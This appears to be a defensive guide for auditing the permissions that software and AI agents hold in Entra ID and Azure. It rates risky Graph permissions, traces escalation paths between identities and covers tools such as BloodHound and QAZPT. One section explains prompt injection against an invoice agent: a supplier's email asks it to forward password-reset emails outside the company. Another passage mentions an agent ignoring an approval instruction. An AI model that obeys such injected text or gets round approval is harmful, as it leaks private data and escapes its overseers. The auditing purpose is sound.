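Copilot Studio agents can also run with the credentials of whoever built them. The unsigned guide at msft-ai-security.pages.dev warns that everyone who uses such an agent works with the builder's access, and that the logs may not show the builder's name. The guide is a weak source, but the claim is easy to check in each agent's authentication settings. If the finance director built an assistant this way and shared it with the whole company, a list of an employee's permissions would not show that the employee can now read the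 director's files through the assistant.

An agent on a developer's laptop can be even harder to find. If it uses a command-line tool that the developer has already signed in to, Entra ID records only the developer and the tool. The "Is Agent" filter in Microsoft's sign-in logs can't pick out an agent that has no identity in the directory, so the auditor has to look for it on the laptop or ask the developer.

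### Agents that use keys and connectors

Some agents reach a service with an API key or a stored connection. Even in Foundry, only some tools let an agent sign in with its agent identity. Microsoft says other tools may use keys or the user's sign-in, and some can use the managed identity of the whole project. When a tool uses the project's managed identity, the permissions are recorded in that identity's Azure role assignments, and the agent's own record can be empty.

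For Foundry agents, the auditor can review the connections in each project and note how each one authenticates. For other agents, this information may be in configuration files, a secrets store or the connector's settings. The service an agent connects to often has its own list of tokens, as Salesforce did for Drift. An inventory of Entra ID doesn't include these tokens, and it wouldn't have included the Railway token in the PocketOS incident either.

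A key for an Azure storage account is just as hard to trace, even though the account belongs to the tenant. Azure's records show which identities may fetch the key, but not which programs already have a copy. If the invoice agent has a copy, it can still read the files after losing its Azure roles, until somebody replaces the key.

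## Which permissions let software destroy data, copy it out or take control?

The inventory of a large tenant can contain thousands of grants, from one that lets a program set people's online status in Teams to one that lets a program make anyone a Global Administrator. The auditor doesn't have time to study them all equally, so they need a quick way to rate each grant and a reason for the rating to give when the grant's owner objects.

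An auditor can consider what could happen if a thief had the program's credential, the program had a bug or, for an AI agent, the language model made a bad decision. The serious outcomes mostly involve the ability to destroy data, copy it out or take control.

Permissions are destructive if they let software delete data, shut down a service or lock people out. Lockouts are included because a company whose staff can't sign in can't use its files until the lockout ends, just as if they had been deleted.

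Software can copy data out if it can read private information and get it to somebody outside the company.

Software can take control if it can give itself or someone else more access than it started with, for example by assigning a role, resetting an administrator's password or adding a credential to a more powerful application. Merill's page on the permission *Application.ReadWrite.All* warns that permissions to manage credentials let an application "act as other entities" and use their privileges.

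### Coverage, recovery and approval

Two programs with the same capability can differ greatly in how much harm they could do. Three things make most of the difference.

The harm a permission allows depends first on how much it covers. Quest's *Azure Active Directory Graph* describes the application version of Files.ReadWrite.All as access to files "in all site collections", which means every file in SharePoint. Files.ReadWrite.AppFolder covers only the application's own folder. An Azure role's coverage depends on the level at which it is assigned and on what exists there. The *EntraFalcon* documentation points out that a subscription might be an empty one for testing.

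It also matters whether the company can undo the act. Entra ID keeps deleted users for 30 days, and Azure Backup normally keeps deleted backups for at least 14 days. These protections help only if the company can restore what was deleted before the outage does serious harm, and if the identity that deleted it can't also turn them off. PocketOS lost both its database and its backups through a single token. Copying can't be undone once the data has left the company.

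The last question is whether a person must approve the action. Usually nobody has to, because application permissions work without a user present. An agent may not follow an instruction to wait for approval, as the Replit incident showed, so the requirement has to be enforced by a control that the software can't bypass. Azure Backup, for example, can require permission from the owner of a separate resource before anyone deletes backups.

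Some permissions let software remove approval requirements. Software with RoleManagementPolicy.ReadWrite.Directory, for example, can remove the approval and multi-factor authentication requirements for directory roles, according to Emilien Socchi's list of dangerous permissions, azure-tiering (May 2025 copy on PowerShell Gallery, a script-sharing site).

An auditor can turn this into a simple rule. For each capability an identity has, count how many of these statements are true:

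- It covers more than one team's data or resources.
- The company couldn't undo the harm in time.
- Nobody has to approve the act.

A capability is high risk if three of these factors apply, medium if two apply, and low if one or none applies. Control of the whole tenant is always critical, because software with that control could extend its own coverage, delete backups and remove approvals. These thresholds are judgements. For example, a hospital could reasonably treat one mailbox full of patient records as wide coverage.

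### Sixteen examples

The table below classifies 11 Graph application permissions and five Azure operations. Merill's catalogue, *Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer*, briefly describes each Graph permission, but it mostly uses the wording for the delegated version, which can make the application version look narrower than it is.

| Permission or operation | Capability | Reason | "Write" in the name? |
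|---|---|---|---|
| User.DeleteRestore.All | Destroy or disable | Can delete user accounts throughout the tenant | No |
| Policy.ReadWrite.ConditionalAccess | Destroy or disable | Can block all users from all applications | Yes |
| Files.ReadWrite.All | Destroy, copy out | Can read, change and delete files in all site collections | Yes |
| Files.ReadWrite.AppFolder | Destroy, in one folder | Has full access to the application's own folder | Yes |
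| Mail.Read | Copy out | Can read the mail in every mailbox | No |
| Sites.Read.All | Copy out | Can read the content of every SharePoint site | No |
| Mail.Send | Copy out | Can send mail, and any data in it, as any user | No |
| DeviceLocalCredential.Read.All | Take control | Can read local administrator passwords for company devices | No |
| Application.ReadUpdate.All | Take control | Can add credentials to more powerful applications | No |
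| AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All | Take control | Can grant itself other application permissions | Yes |
| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory | Take control | Can make any identity a Global Administrator | Yes |
| `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/delete` | Destroy | Deletes virtual machines | No |
| `Microsoft.RecoveryServices/Vaults/backupFabrics/protectionContainers/protectedItems/delete` | Destroy | Deletes the backups that could reverse another deletion | No |
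| `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/listKeys/action` | Destroy, copy out | Returns keys for reading and changing the account's data | No |
| `Microsoft.KeyVault/vaults/secrets/getSecret/action` | Copy out, take control | Reads stored passwords and keys, which may open other systems | No |
| `Microsoft.Authorization/roleAssignments/write` | Take control | Can make an identity an Owner at the same level | Yes |

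The danger of the control permissions in the table has been known since at least 2021, when SpecterOps' *Azure Privilege Escalation via Azure API Permissions Abuse* showed that an application with AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All could make itself or anyone else a Global Administrator.

Mail.Send fits the three capabilities less well. Software with this permission could email a customer as the finance director and give new bank details for the next payment. This fraud would not require deleting data, reading private data or gaining extra access. An auditor should note the risk of fraud separately for any permission to send messages in other people's names.

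### Searching names for "Write"

Searching the inventory for "Write" and reviewing only the results would miss ten of the 16 entries in the table. But the table's entries are there partly to show different kinds of names, so a list that somebody compiled for another purpose is a fairer test of this shortcut.

Searching for "Write" in permission names finds 38 of the 41 permissions in the copy of azure-tiering on PowerShell Gallery. It misses Application.ReadUpdate.All, User.DeleteRestore.All and User.EnableDisableAccount.All. Of the 58 application permissions that *EntraFalcon* rates, the search misses 17, including 11 that give access to mail, calendars, chats, files or sites. It does better on azure-tiering because azure-tiering mainly covers ways to take control, which usually involve changing something. The search is therefore a decent way to find permissions that give control but a poor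 way to find those that let software copy data out.

Read permissions are easy to underestimate. According to Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), an attacker who has an application's credential needs only the Sites.Read.All permission to copy a customer's SharePoint content.

Many permissions that allow changes don't have "Write" in their names. *Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer* lists RoleAssignmentSchedule.Remove.Directory, which lets software delete all active role assignments in the directory. It also lists Sites.FullControl.All, Channel.Delete.All and DeviceManagementManagedDevices.PrivilegedOperations.All. The last of these allows remote actions on company devices, such as wiping them.

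Many Azure operation names end in "action", whether the operation restarts a machine or returns a storage key. Adding "delete" to the search would still miss listKeys, which returns storage keys, and the wildcard asterisk in the Contributor role.

The search also flags permissions that can do little harm, such as Files.ReadWrite.AppFolder and TeamsTab.ReadWriteSelfForTeam.All, which lets a Teams app manage only its own tabs. It skips Sites.Selected, which restricts an application to chosen SharePoint sites, because the name doesn't contain "Write". However, an administrator can use Sites.Selected to give an application write access to a site.

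Permission descriptions help, but they can also be wrong. For example, the catalogue describes RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Defender as permission to "Read M365 Defender RBAC configuration", with no mention of writing.

A better search would include verbs such as Update, Delete, Remove, Manage, FullControl, Send and Export, plus every Read permission for mail, files, sites, chats and credentials. It would also return more permissions that are harmless, which is acceptable if the auditor uses the results to decide what to read first. The auditor shouldn't treat a permission as safe just because its name didn't match.

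### How the published schemes choose

Several people and companies have already rated Graph permissions, so an auditor can start from their ratings. But each scheme uses its own criterion, so the same permission can have very different ratings in two schemes without either being wrong.

Socchi's azure-tiering list puts a permission in Tier 0 if there is a known path from it to Global Administrator. Microsoft coined the term "Tier 0" for the assets, roles and accounts that need the most protection, according to TrustedSec's *Securing Entra ID Administration*. Socchi gives a short reason for each permission, which makes the list easy to check.

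Those reasons show that the criterion is looser than it sounds. In the copy on PowerShell Gallery, seven of the 41 entries have no demonstrated path to Global Administrator:

- Four are there because an attacker could make the tenant unusable and demand a ransom. User.DeleteRestore.All is one of them.
- Two are old permissions that Socchi keeps on the list until Microsoft removes them completely.
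- One, Synchronization.ReadWrite.All, is marked as untested.

Other entries depend on the tenant. Organization.ReadWrite.All leads to Global Administrator only if the tenant lets people sign in with certificates. The auditor can therefore use a Tier 0 rating to identify which path to look for, but must still check whether that path exists in the tenant.

The same file separately lists eight permissions for access to data, including Mail.ReadWrite and Files.ReadWrite.All but not Mail.Read or Files.Read.All. Anyone who used only this file would miss an application that can read every mailbox but can't change anything.

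Cloud-Architekt's *EntraOps*, a personal research project, classifies permissions by the sensitivity of what they manage, based on Microsoft's Enterprise Access Model. It covers directory roles, Graph permissions, device management and several other systems, and its Graph data includes agent identities. Its highest tier, "Control Plane", means access to the most sensitive identities and settings, whereas in Azure the term means all operations that manage resources.

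EntraOps can also take into account what a permission applies to, which a list of permission names can't show. In one example, a person has the role "Catalog owner" for a catalogue from which employees can request access. The name sounds harmless, but the catalogue includes access that lets someone change administrators' passwords. EntraOps therefore puts the role in Tier 0, the same tier as the catalogue's contents.

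Organisations can customise the classification, and most will need to extend it. *Privileged Identity & Access in Microsoft Entra* (Cloud-Architekt, 2021) reports that many role actions are still unclassified and that some ratings may need review. Nobody has assessed the unclassified actions yet, so it isn't safe to treat them as low risk.

*EntraFalcon* rates 58 application permissions and about 80 delegated ones, many with the same names, as Dangerous, High, Medium or Low. The ten Dangerous application permissions include RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory and Application.ReadUpdate.All. Unlike azure-tiering, *EntraFalcon* rates read access to files and sites as High.

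The ratings contribute to an impact score. The tool multiplies this by a likelihood score, which reflects how easily somebody could take over or influence the identity. According to the documentation, the result is a basic evaluation for sorting the reports. The ratings warrant some caution, because the list of delegated permissions includes Directory.AccessAsUser.All twice, once rated High and once Medium.

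Microsoft's "privileged" label applies to directory roles and the actions they contain. A permission is privileged if it can be used to delegate management of the directory to others, change credentials or access policies, or reach restricted data (Microsoft, 2024). A role is privileged if it contains at least one such permission. Global Administrator and Helpdesk Administrator therefore have the same label, though Global Administrator controls the tenant and Helpdesk Administrator mostly resets passwords for ordinary users.

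TrustedSec's *Managing Privileged Roles in Microsoft Entra ID* questions whether an Application Developer needs the same protections as a Global Administrator, and proposes its own tiers. The larger problem for an audit of software is that the "privileged" label doesn't cover Graph application permissions, so a service principal with Mail.Read and no directory role would have nothing labelled privileged. The label's definition also doesn't mention deleting data.

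Two commercial schemes distinguish more clearly between control of the tenant and access to data. Tenable rates its finding *Dangerous Application Permissions Affecting the Tenant* as High and *Dangerous Application Permissions Affecting Data* as Medium. CoreView reserves Critical for permissions that let software take over the tenant, and rates access to every mailbox or file, including Mail.Read, as High. *EntraFalcon* rates Files.Read.All as High but Mail.Read as Medium. CoreView's rating of Mail.Read makes more sense for most companies, because it's hard to see why their mail would generally be less sensitive than their files.

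All of these lists also go out of date. *Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer* now includes PrivilegedAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.EntraAppRole, which can create scheduled assignments of application permissions. Judging by that description, its holder might be able to grant itself more access, much as with AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All. Neither *EntraFalcon* nor the May 2025 copy of azure-tiering rates it. An auditor who finds it in a tenant should treat it as a control permission until someone tests it.

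### A permission rated both Tier 0 and Medium

The schemes differ sharply on User.ReadWrite.All, which lets software change any user's profile. The azure-tiering scheme puts it in Tier 0, but *EntraFalcon* rates it Medium, the same as permission to read calendars.

The disagreement is about dynamic groups, whose members Entra ID selects automatically from details in users' profiles. Suppose a company has a group for everyone whose department is "Cloud Operations", and that group is an Owner of the main Azure subscription. Software with User.ReadWrite.All could change an ordinary user's department to "Cloud Operations". Entra ID would then add the user to the group, making them an Owner without anyone assigning them a role.

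Socchi counts this path because it can exist, but it exists only in tenants where a dynamic group has powerful access and depends on a property that the software can edit. *EntraFalcon* gives the permission a lower rating but checks separately for dynamic groups with potentially dangerous rules, so its report can still show the problem in the group's entry.

An auditor can settle the question for a particular tenant by listing its dynamic groups, their rules and their roles. If none of the groups has sensitive access, this path to control doesn't exist, and Medium is reasonable. If one of them is an Owner of a production subscription, the permission should get the higher rating. A new group can change the answer, so it's worth recording the reason with the rating.

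Sources also disagree about how dangerous Directory.ReadWrite.All is. In azure-tiering it is Tier 0 because its holder can join groups that have powerful Azure roles. SpecterOps' *Directory.ReadWrite.All Is Not As Powerful As You Might Think* argues that people wrongly equate it with Global Administrator and may therefore neglect more dangerous permissions. SpecterOps agrees that it can lead to serious attacks in some configurations, so the two sides disagree less than their ratings suggest.

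### When reading is enough to copy data out

Whether Mail.Read alone is enough to copy data out depends on who is misusing it. It is enough for a thief with the program's credential, who can call Graph directly and receive the messages in the reply.

An attacker without the credential can try to trick the program. That is difficult with the nightly mail counter, which only counts messages. An AI agent is easier to trick because a language model may follow instructions in the text it reads.

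The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that together let an outsider steal data in this way:

- The agent can access private data.
- The agent reads text or images that an attacker could have written.
- The agent can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data.

A supplier's message to an invoice agent might include a line asking the agent to forward the latest password-reset emails to an outside address. The model receives the agent's real instructions and the supplier's message as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts come from somebody entitled to give it orders. Willison named this attack "prompt injection".

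A mailbox meets two of the conditions, since it contains private messages and anybody can send mail to it. An agent with only Mail.Read and Mail.Send therefore meets all three. The main weakness of rating permissions one at a time is that it misses combinations like this. Neither permission is in azure-tiering's Tier 0, and *EntraFalcon* rates both as Medium.

Removing Mail.Send may not stop an agent from sending stolen data out. Willison points out that an agent can also do this by making a web request, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. An agent that can browse the web can therefore leak data even if the directory lists no permission to send anything. The auditor has to check the agent's tools and network access as well as its grants, and ask the developer whether the agent reads anything that outsiders can write.

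Some vendors sell filters meant to detect malicious instructions. Willison is suspicious of claims that these filters catch 95% of attacks, and says that 95% would be "very much a failing grade" in web security. Sending another email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through. A filter may still be worth having, but it doesn't justify a lower rating for an agent that can read every mailbox.

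Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three conditions together. Vendors that fixed reported attacks usually did it by blocking the way data could leave. An agent that has to read suppliers' mail can't avoid untrusted text, so the realistic choices are to reduce the private data it can access or to restrict where it can send data.

### Scoring an invoice agent

Suppose one subsidiary has built its own invoice agent and registered it as an ordinary application. The agent reads suppliers' messages and answers them without anyone checking the replies. It has three grants:

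- Mail.Read, as an application permission with no restriction in Exchange
- Mail.Send, also unrestricted
- The Azure role Storage Blob Data Contributor on the storage account that holds the subsidiary's invoices

The storage account keeps deleted files and containers for 14 days, and the agent's role doesn't let it change that setting. The rule gives these results:

| Capability | More than one team's data? | Impossible to undo in time? | No approval needed? | Rating |
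|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy or disable | No | No | Yes | Low |
| Copy out | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Take control | No direct grant | No direct grant | No direct grant | None, but see below |

The mail permissions are the urgent problem because a single message from a stranger could make the agent send mail from any employee's mailbox. The storage role looks the most alarming of the three because it lets the agent delete every invoice, but the company could restore the files, and the role covers only one team's data.

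The empty row for control also needs a note about a risk that the rule doesn't rate. None of the three grants can assign a role or add a credential, but software that reads employees' mailboxes could use password-reset messages to get into accounts in other systems.

The first improvement is to use Exchange to restrict both mail permissions to the invoices mailbox. The agent can still do its job, and the rating for copying drops to medium because the agent can no longer reach other teams' mail. The agent still satisfies Willison's three conditions inside that mailbox, so one supplier could try to make it reveal another supplier's prices.

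The subsidiary could also require a clerk to approve replies to addresses that have never sent an invoice, and the mail system would have to enforce this. Approval makes it harder for a stranger to trick the agent into sending data out, but a thief with a stolen credential could still read the mailbox through Graph without sending any mail, so the rating should stay at medium. If somebody later gives the agent a web browsing tool, the agent will also be able to send data out without the clerk seeing it.

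## How can an identity reach more than it was granted?

A list of direct grants understates what an identity can do because it leaves out the other identities it controls. For example, anyone who can add a credential to the invoice agent's app registration can sign in as the agent and read every mailbox, even if their own permissions are ordinary. The agent itself has no grant that lets it take control of anything.

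Quarkslab gives a worse example, in which a user owns an app registration whose service principal is a Global Administrator. The user has no privileged role, so a quick check of the account in the portal shows nothing wrong, but the user can do anything a Global Administrator can.

### Five control links to look for

A control link is a relationship that lets one identity use another's permissions.

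The simplest way for an identity to reach more than it was granted is through ownership of an app registration, because the owner can add credentials to it and then act as its service principal. Owning only the service principal gives less access, since it doesn't include control of the registration. Quarkslab notes that owners accumulate over time and that companies rarely remove them. An auditor should look for ordinary users who own powerful applications, such as developers who have since moved to another team.

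Members of a group get the group's permissions, so anyone who can add members can grant those permissions. *Introducing BloodHound 4.3* (Robbins, 2023) lists three Graph permissions that let software add members to ordinary security groups: Directory.ReadWrite.All, Group.ReadWrite.All and GroupMember.ReadWrite.All. These permissions don't work on "role-assignable" groups, the protected kind that can hold directory roles. But ordinary groups can hold Azure roles, so it's worth searching for any that have the Owner role on a subscription.

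Some identities can add credentials to other applications. The Application Administrator role and the Graph permission Application.ReadWrite.All both give control over nearly every application in the tenant. ServicePrincipalEndpoint.ReadWrite.All is easier to overlook because its name sounds like a network setting. According to Robbins, it lets software add new owners to every service principal. Robbins also listed several directory roles that could do this in 2023, including Directory Synchronization Accounts, which Microsoft lets agents hold. Microsoft may have narrowed that role since, so the auditor should check its current definition.

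A federated identity credential names an outside identity that an application trusts. Its main parts are the issuer, which is the system that issues that identity's tokens, and the subject, which is the identity itself, such as a managed identity, a Kubernetes service account or a GitHub repository. Anything that can get a matching token from the issuer can sign in as the application, as SpecterOps' *AZAuthenticatesTo* explains. There is no secret to replace after a break-in, so the trust lasts until somebody deletes the credential. The auditor should find out who controls each credential's subject. For a GitHub repository, that includes everyone who can change its workflows.

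Anyone who controls a machine also controls its managed identity. Someone with the Virtual Machine Contributor role can run code on the machine, and that code can use the identity. The same applies to other resources that can have a managed identity, such as web apps and Automation accounts. An identity that has only an Azure role can therefore reach Graph permissions. The auditor should list the machines whose identities hold Graph permissions or directory roles, and then everyone who can manage those machines, including Contributors on the whole subscription.

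An agent blueprint is another shared point of control, linked to each of its agents. Stored secrets also create links, because an identity that can read a key vault controls any application whose secret is in the vault. Quarkslab considers chains through stored secrets to be about the limit of what regular tools can audit.

### Adding up permissions in a graph

These links form a directed graph whose nodes are users, applications, managed identities and groups. Each one-way link from one node to another means that the first can use the second's permissions.

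Let P(x) be the permissions granted directly to node x. Let R(x) be the set of nodes that can be reached from x by following links, including x itself. The effective permissions of x are then:

```
E(x) = the union of P(y) for every y in R(x)
```

Delegated permissions belong in their own column, because someone who takes over an application doesn't automatically get them.

Suppose the company has these five nodes. To keep the example small, we combine each application with its app registration into one node, and the build machine with its managed identity into another.

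| Node | Direct permission |
|---|---|
| Ben, a developer | None |
| Deployment application | Manage the build machine |
| Build machine | Read the code archive |
| Payroll group | Change the payroll files |
| Mail counter | Read basic mail in all mailboxes |

There are five links between them:

| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Deployment application | Ben owns its app registration |
| Deployment application | Build machine | The application can run code on the machine |
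| Build machine | Deployment application | The application trusts the machine's identity through a federated credential |
| Build machine | Payroll group | The machine's identity is a member |
| Build machine | Mail counter | The counter trusts the machine's identity through a federated credential |

Calculating a node's effective permissions by simply adding its own permissions to the totals of the nodes it links to would never finish here. The deployment application's total depends on the build machine's, which depends on the deployment application's.

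A program can avoid the endless loop by skipping any node it is still working on, but it may then get the wrong answer. If it starts with the build machine, it might go next to the deployment application, whose only link leads back to the machine. The program skips that link and saves a total of one permission for the application. When it later gets to Ben, it reuses the saved total and reports one permission instead of the correct four.

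QAZPT, a free tool that Rolland (2026) introduced on Quarkslab's blog, solves this with Tarjan's algorithm. The algorithm finds every set of nodes that can all reach one another. Nodes in such a set must have the same effective permissions, so the tool merges them into one node. The calculation then goes like this:

1. The deployment application and the build machine can reach each other, so they become one node with two permissions.
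2. The payroll group and the mail counter have no outgoing links, so each keeps its single permission.
3. The merged node adds the permissions of the group and the counter to its own, which makes four.
4. Ben has no permissions to contribute and gets the merged node's four.
5. The deployment application and the build machine each receive the merged node's total of four.

Without the cycle, each total depends only on totals already completed, so the calculation always ends. A separate search from each identity would also work if it never visited a node twice, but it would repeat much of the same work for thousands of identities.

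Ben has no permissions in any list of grants, but can change the payroll files and see basic details of everyone's mail. QAZPT also records which node each permission came from, so the auditor can find the source in its output.

Adding an identity's own permissions to those of the identities it controls also helps reveal dangerous combinations. For example, suppose one identity can read all mail and controls another that can send it. The inventory lists neither identity with both permissions, but the first identity's total includes both.

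### BloodHound and QAZPT

BloodHound, from SpecterOps, is the best-known tool for this kind of graph. A companion program, AzureHound, collects the records from Entra ID and Azure, and BloodHound searches them for attack paths, which are chains of control links that an intruder could follow. An auditor can use it to find out, for example, how Ben could become a Global Administrator. QAZPT is better suited to finding everything Ben can do, and it exports the results for every identity as a table.

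| | BloodHound with AzureHound | QAZPT |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Paths between objects | Total permissions of each identity |
| Azure roles | Yes, for the resources it models | No |
| On-demand directory roles (PIM) | Yes | No |
| Permissions through groups | Follows membership | Directory roles, but not app roles |
| Federated identity credentials | Since March 2026 | Only if the trusted identity is internal |
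| Permission to read mail or files | No | Graph permissions only |

BloodHound separates a grant from what the grant makes possible. Robbins explains that it records who holds Application.ReadWrite.All but leaves that record out of its paths. It instead works out what the grant allows, such as adding a secret to each application, and searches those abilities. An auditor can therefore use the same data to list grants and trace their effects.

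Quarkslab's *QAZPT* would wrongly report no gain for Ben, because it doesn't read Azure roles. Three of the four permissions are Azure roles, and so is the grant that links the deployment application to the build machine. QAZPT would correctly report that the build machine can read mail. According to its documentation, the tool is a work in progress and covers only some of the powerful directory roles.

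BloodHound should find the route from Ben to the payroll group. But the reference pages from SpecterOps list no node for storage accounts and only seven Graph permissions, none specifically about mail or files. The auditor would see that Ben can reach the group, but not that the group can change payroll files. SpecterOps (2026) describes a new link from each federated credential to its application, but not one from a managed identity to the credential that trusts it, so the auditor may need to match these two manually by comparing the credential's subject with the managed identity's object ID.

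To work around the two tools' gaps, an auditor can use BloodHound to find the nodes an identity can reach, R(x), and then look up each node's permissions, P(y), in the inventory and the table of Azure roles.

Extensions fill some of the remaining gaps. Naunheim and Christensen, in *Tier Breakers*, show how EntraOps can add on-demand group membership and roles from Microsoft's device management and security products to BloodHound. The paid edition of BloodHound has an extension for AI agents, which was in preview in July 2026, according to SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026).

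No tool can follow links inside another company's tenant, so the customer's graph leaves out anyone who controls a vendor's application from the vendor's tenant. QAZPT separately lists applications that have no local registration so that somebody can review them.

### Paths that may not work

The main objection to this method is that it exaggerates what an identity can reach, because a path it finds may depend on conditions that aren't met. QAZPT, for example, treats permission to change passwords as control over users, although Quarkslab says this is true only if the tenant doesn't enforce multi-factor authentication. The tool also ignores the limits on directory roles, so someone who administers a single application may appear to control all of them.

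Some evidence supports the objection. *Start thinking in graphs* (Elmiger, Lemoudden and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which two teams of testers attacked a network of more than a thousand virtual machines. Attack graphs predicted the results poorly. The experimenters attributed this to inaccurate scanning for software flaws and to mistakes about what privileges each flaw gave an attacker.

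Permission graphs avoid the first problem because they use the cloud's records, which are much more reliable than a scan that finds about half the flaws. They can still have the second, because someone has to decide what each permission allows. For example, Quarkslab's note on how much control User.ReadWrite.All gives over users is marked "Unclear".

Elmiger and colleagues accept that multi-factor authentication and approval requirements make a path harder to follow, but argue that a company first has to know the path exists. In their test tenant, they followed one from an ordinary user to Global Administrator. It went through a group that the user could activate on demand and then a deployment system, and the on-demand step didn't block it.

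That reply is convincing for paths that run through software, because a service principal doesn't go through multi-factor authentication and usually nobody has to approve what it does. The objection is stronger for paths that begin with a person, such as Ben, whose account may be well protected. Even then, the protection mostly keeps other people from using his account and doesn't stop Ben from following the path himself.

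A sensible compromise is to record the condition for each link and calculate the paths twice, once with all the links and once with only those that would work today. The difference shows which paths a single setting blocks. If turning off one approval rule would give 40 more identities a route to Global Administrator, the company should know that before someone turns it off for convenience. The result for today's working links isn't a firm upper limit either, because the graph may be missing links.

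### Which link to remove first

Once the graph exists, an auditor can test a fix on it before changing the tenant. The auditor deletes one link, repeats the calculation and counts how many identities can no longer reach the sensitive permission.

In the example, Ben, the deployment application and the build machine can all reach the payroll group's permission:

| Link removed | Identities that lose access to payroll |
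|---|---|
| Build machine to payroll group | 3 |
| Deployment application to build machine | 2 |
| Ben to deployment application | 1 |
| Build machine to deployment application | 0 |
| Build machine to mail counter | 0 |

Removing the build machine from the payroll group is the best fix, provided the machine doesn't need to change payroll files. If it does, the next option is to remove the deployment application's right to manage the machine. Deleting the deployment application's federated credential would not reduce access to payroll files, even though that credential is half of the cycle.

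Elmiger and colleagues tested a fix in a test tenant with 24 users by measuring how many had a path to Global Administrator. Removing one service principal's right to grant roles lowered the share from 62% to 54%, or from 15 users to 13. The researchers had created the users and permissions themselves, so the percentages can't be generalized to ordinary companies. The test does show that removing a link close to the top role can leave most of the other routes open.

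The vendor's figures are far more impressive, but they count attack paths, and those counts grow very quickly. *BloodHound sniffs out attack paths in Okta, GitHub, and Mac environments* reports that fixing one critical problem blocks more than 17,000 paths on average. If 500 users each have 40 routes to the same powerful application, removing that application's role cuts 20,000 paths but changes access for only 500 users. The number of identities that lose access is a better measure, and it's easier to explain to whoever has to approve the fix.

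BloodHound now also takes into account how many links separate a finding from Tier 0, according to SpecterOps' *Release Summary* (2026). Distance is a reasonable guide to urgency, but a short path that affects one well-protected administrator may matter less than a longer one that starts from every developer's account.

A link that scores zero can still be harmful. Suppose Ben also belonged to the payroll group directly. Removing only one of his two routes would leave his access unchanged, so neither link's score would count Ben, even though removing both would end his access. The auditor should therefore recalculate the scores after each fix and, for the most sensitive permissions, keep removing links until only the identities that need access still have a path.

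## How do you tell that a granted permission is not needed?

Ratings and control paths show how much harm a grant could do, but not whether the program could work without it. To answer that, an auditor has to compare three sets of permissions for each identity:

- G, the permissions that somebody granted
- U, the permissions that the identity used during the period the logs cover
- N, the permissions that it needs for its work

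An identity's excessive permissions are those it has been granted but doesn't need. No record lists the permissions it needs, so auditors usually look for granted permissions it hasn't used, and the result can be very different.

Suppose the nightly mail counter has four application permissions on Microsoft Graph. Besides counting mail, it lists the company's groups every night to label its results, and each January it produces a yearly report on mailbox use. The auditor has 90 days of logs from the summer.

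| Permission | In U? | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Mail.ReadBasic | Yes | Yes |
| Mail.Send | No | No |
| Reports.Read.All | No | Yes, every January |
| Group.ReadWrite.All | Yes, to list groups | No, because GroupMember.Read.All is enough |

Here G − U contains Mail.Send and Reports.Read.All, while G − N contains Mail.Send and Group.ReadWrite.All. An auditor who removed every unused permission would be right to remove Mail.Send, but removing Reports.Read.All would break the January report. The counter would also keep Group.ReadWrite.All, which lets it change and delete groups, because it had used that permission, though only to read a list.

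So G − U, the permissions granted but not used, can include a permission that is needed but went unused for the whole period. It can also leave out a permission that was used but is much broader than the work requires.

### From a logged call to the least permission

Microsoft Graph activity logs record the requests that Graph processes for a tenant. According to Microsoft, each entry includes the application, the HTTP method (such as GET or DELETE), the address and the result. The Roles field lists the application permissions in the token, not the permission the request used. Since the token contains every application permission granted to the application, every entry for the mail counter would include Mail.Send.

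The auditor has to start from the API call and find the least permission that allows it. A Practical 365 article describes several ways to look this up, including Microsoft's documentation and the PowerShell command `Find-MgGraphPermission`. Graph Explorer also shows every permission that would work for a query, so the auditor still has to choose the narrowest. The article calls the alternative "guess and over-permission", which means adding permissions until the code runs.

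LeastPrivilegedMSGraph, one of the inventory tools described earlier, automates the lookup for a whole tenant:

1. It lists each application's Graph permissions.
2. It reads the application's calls from the logs and replaces the identifiers in them, so that calls about 500 different users become one pattern such as `GET /users/{id}`.
3. It looks up which permissions allow each pattern.
4. It calculates a minimal set of permissions that covers all the patterns.
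5. It compares that set with the permissions granted.

*Step by step guide for getting up and running*, by Mynster, who wrote the tool, gives the example of an application that has Group.ReadWrite.All but only sends GET requests to `/groups`. The tool suggests GroupMember.Read.All instead. In another of Mynster's examples, a monitoring product only makes calls that DeviceManagementManagedDevices.Read.All covers, so its other Graph permissions show up as excess.

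The fourth step is a version of the "set cover" problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item. But the fewest permissions don't always give the least access. For example, Directory.Read.All alone would let a program read both users and groups, but User.Read.All and GroupMember.Read.All together expose less of the directory. A reviewer should check any suggestion that replaces several narrow permissions with a broad one.

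The tool also lists calls that it can't match to a permission, and an application with unmatched calls may need more permissions than the tool suggests. By default, it retrieves at most 100,000 log entries per application (LeastPrivilegedMSGraph, *Get-AppActivityData*), so it may miss some of a very busy application's calls. The current version had 81 downloads on its page (Mynster, 2026, *LeastPrivilegedMSGraph*), so few people have tested it. That version removed a setup command that the step-by-step guide still includes.

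Even if you could match every logged call to the permissions that allow it, you wouldn't always know which permissions the program needs. For example, a program that lists users may need their full profiles, or only their names and identifiers. In the second case, User.ReadBasic.All is enough, but the log doesn't record which parts of the reply the program used.

A grant that was once as narrow as possible can also become excessive when Microsoft adds a narrower permission, even if the application hasn't changed. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) reports that applications that create accounts can now use User.Create, and those that only modify accounts can use User.ReadUpdate.All. Both previously needed User.ReadWrite.All. The article suggests checking the list of app roles on Graph's service principal for new entries.

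### What each log omits, costs and keeps

Graph activity logs record only requests to Microsoft Graph. Sign-in logs show when an identity requested a token, and the Azure activity log shows what identities did to Azure resources.

| Log | What it omits | Cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph activity logs | Calls to other services | An Entra ID P1 or P2 licence, plus storage | As long as the customer stores it |
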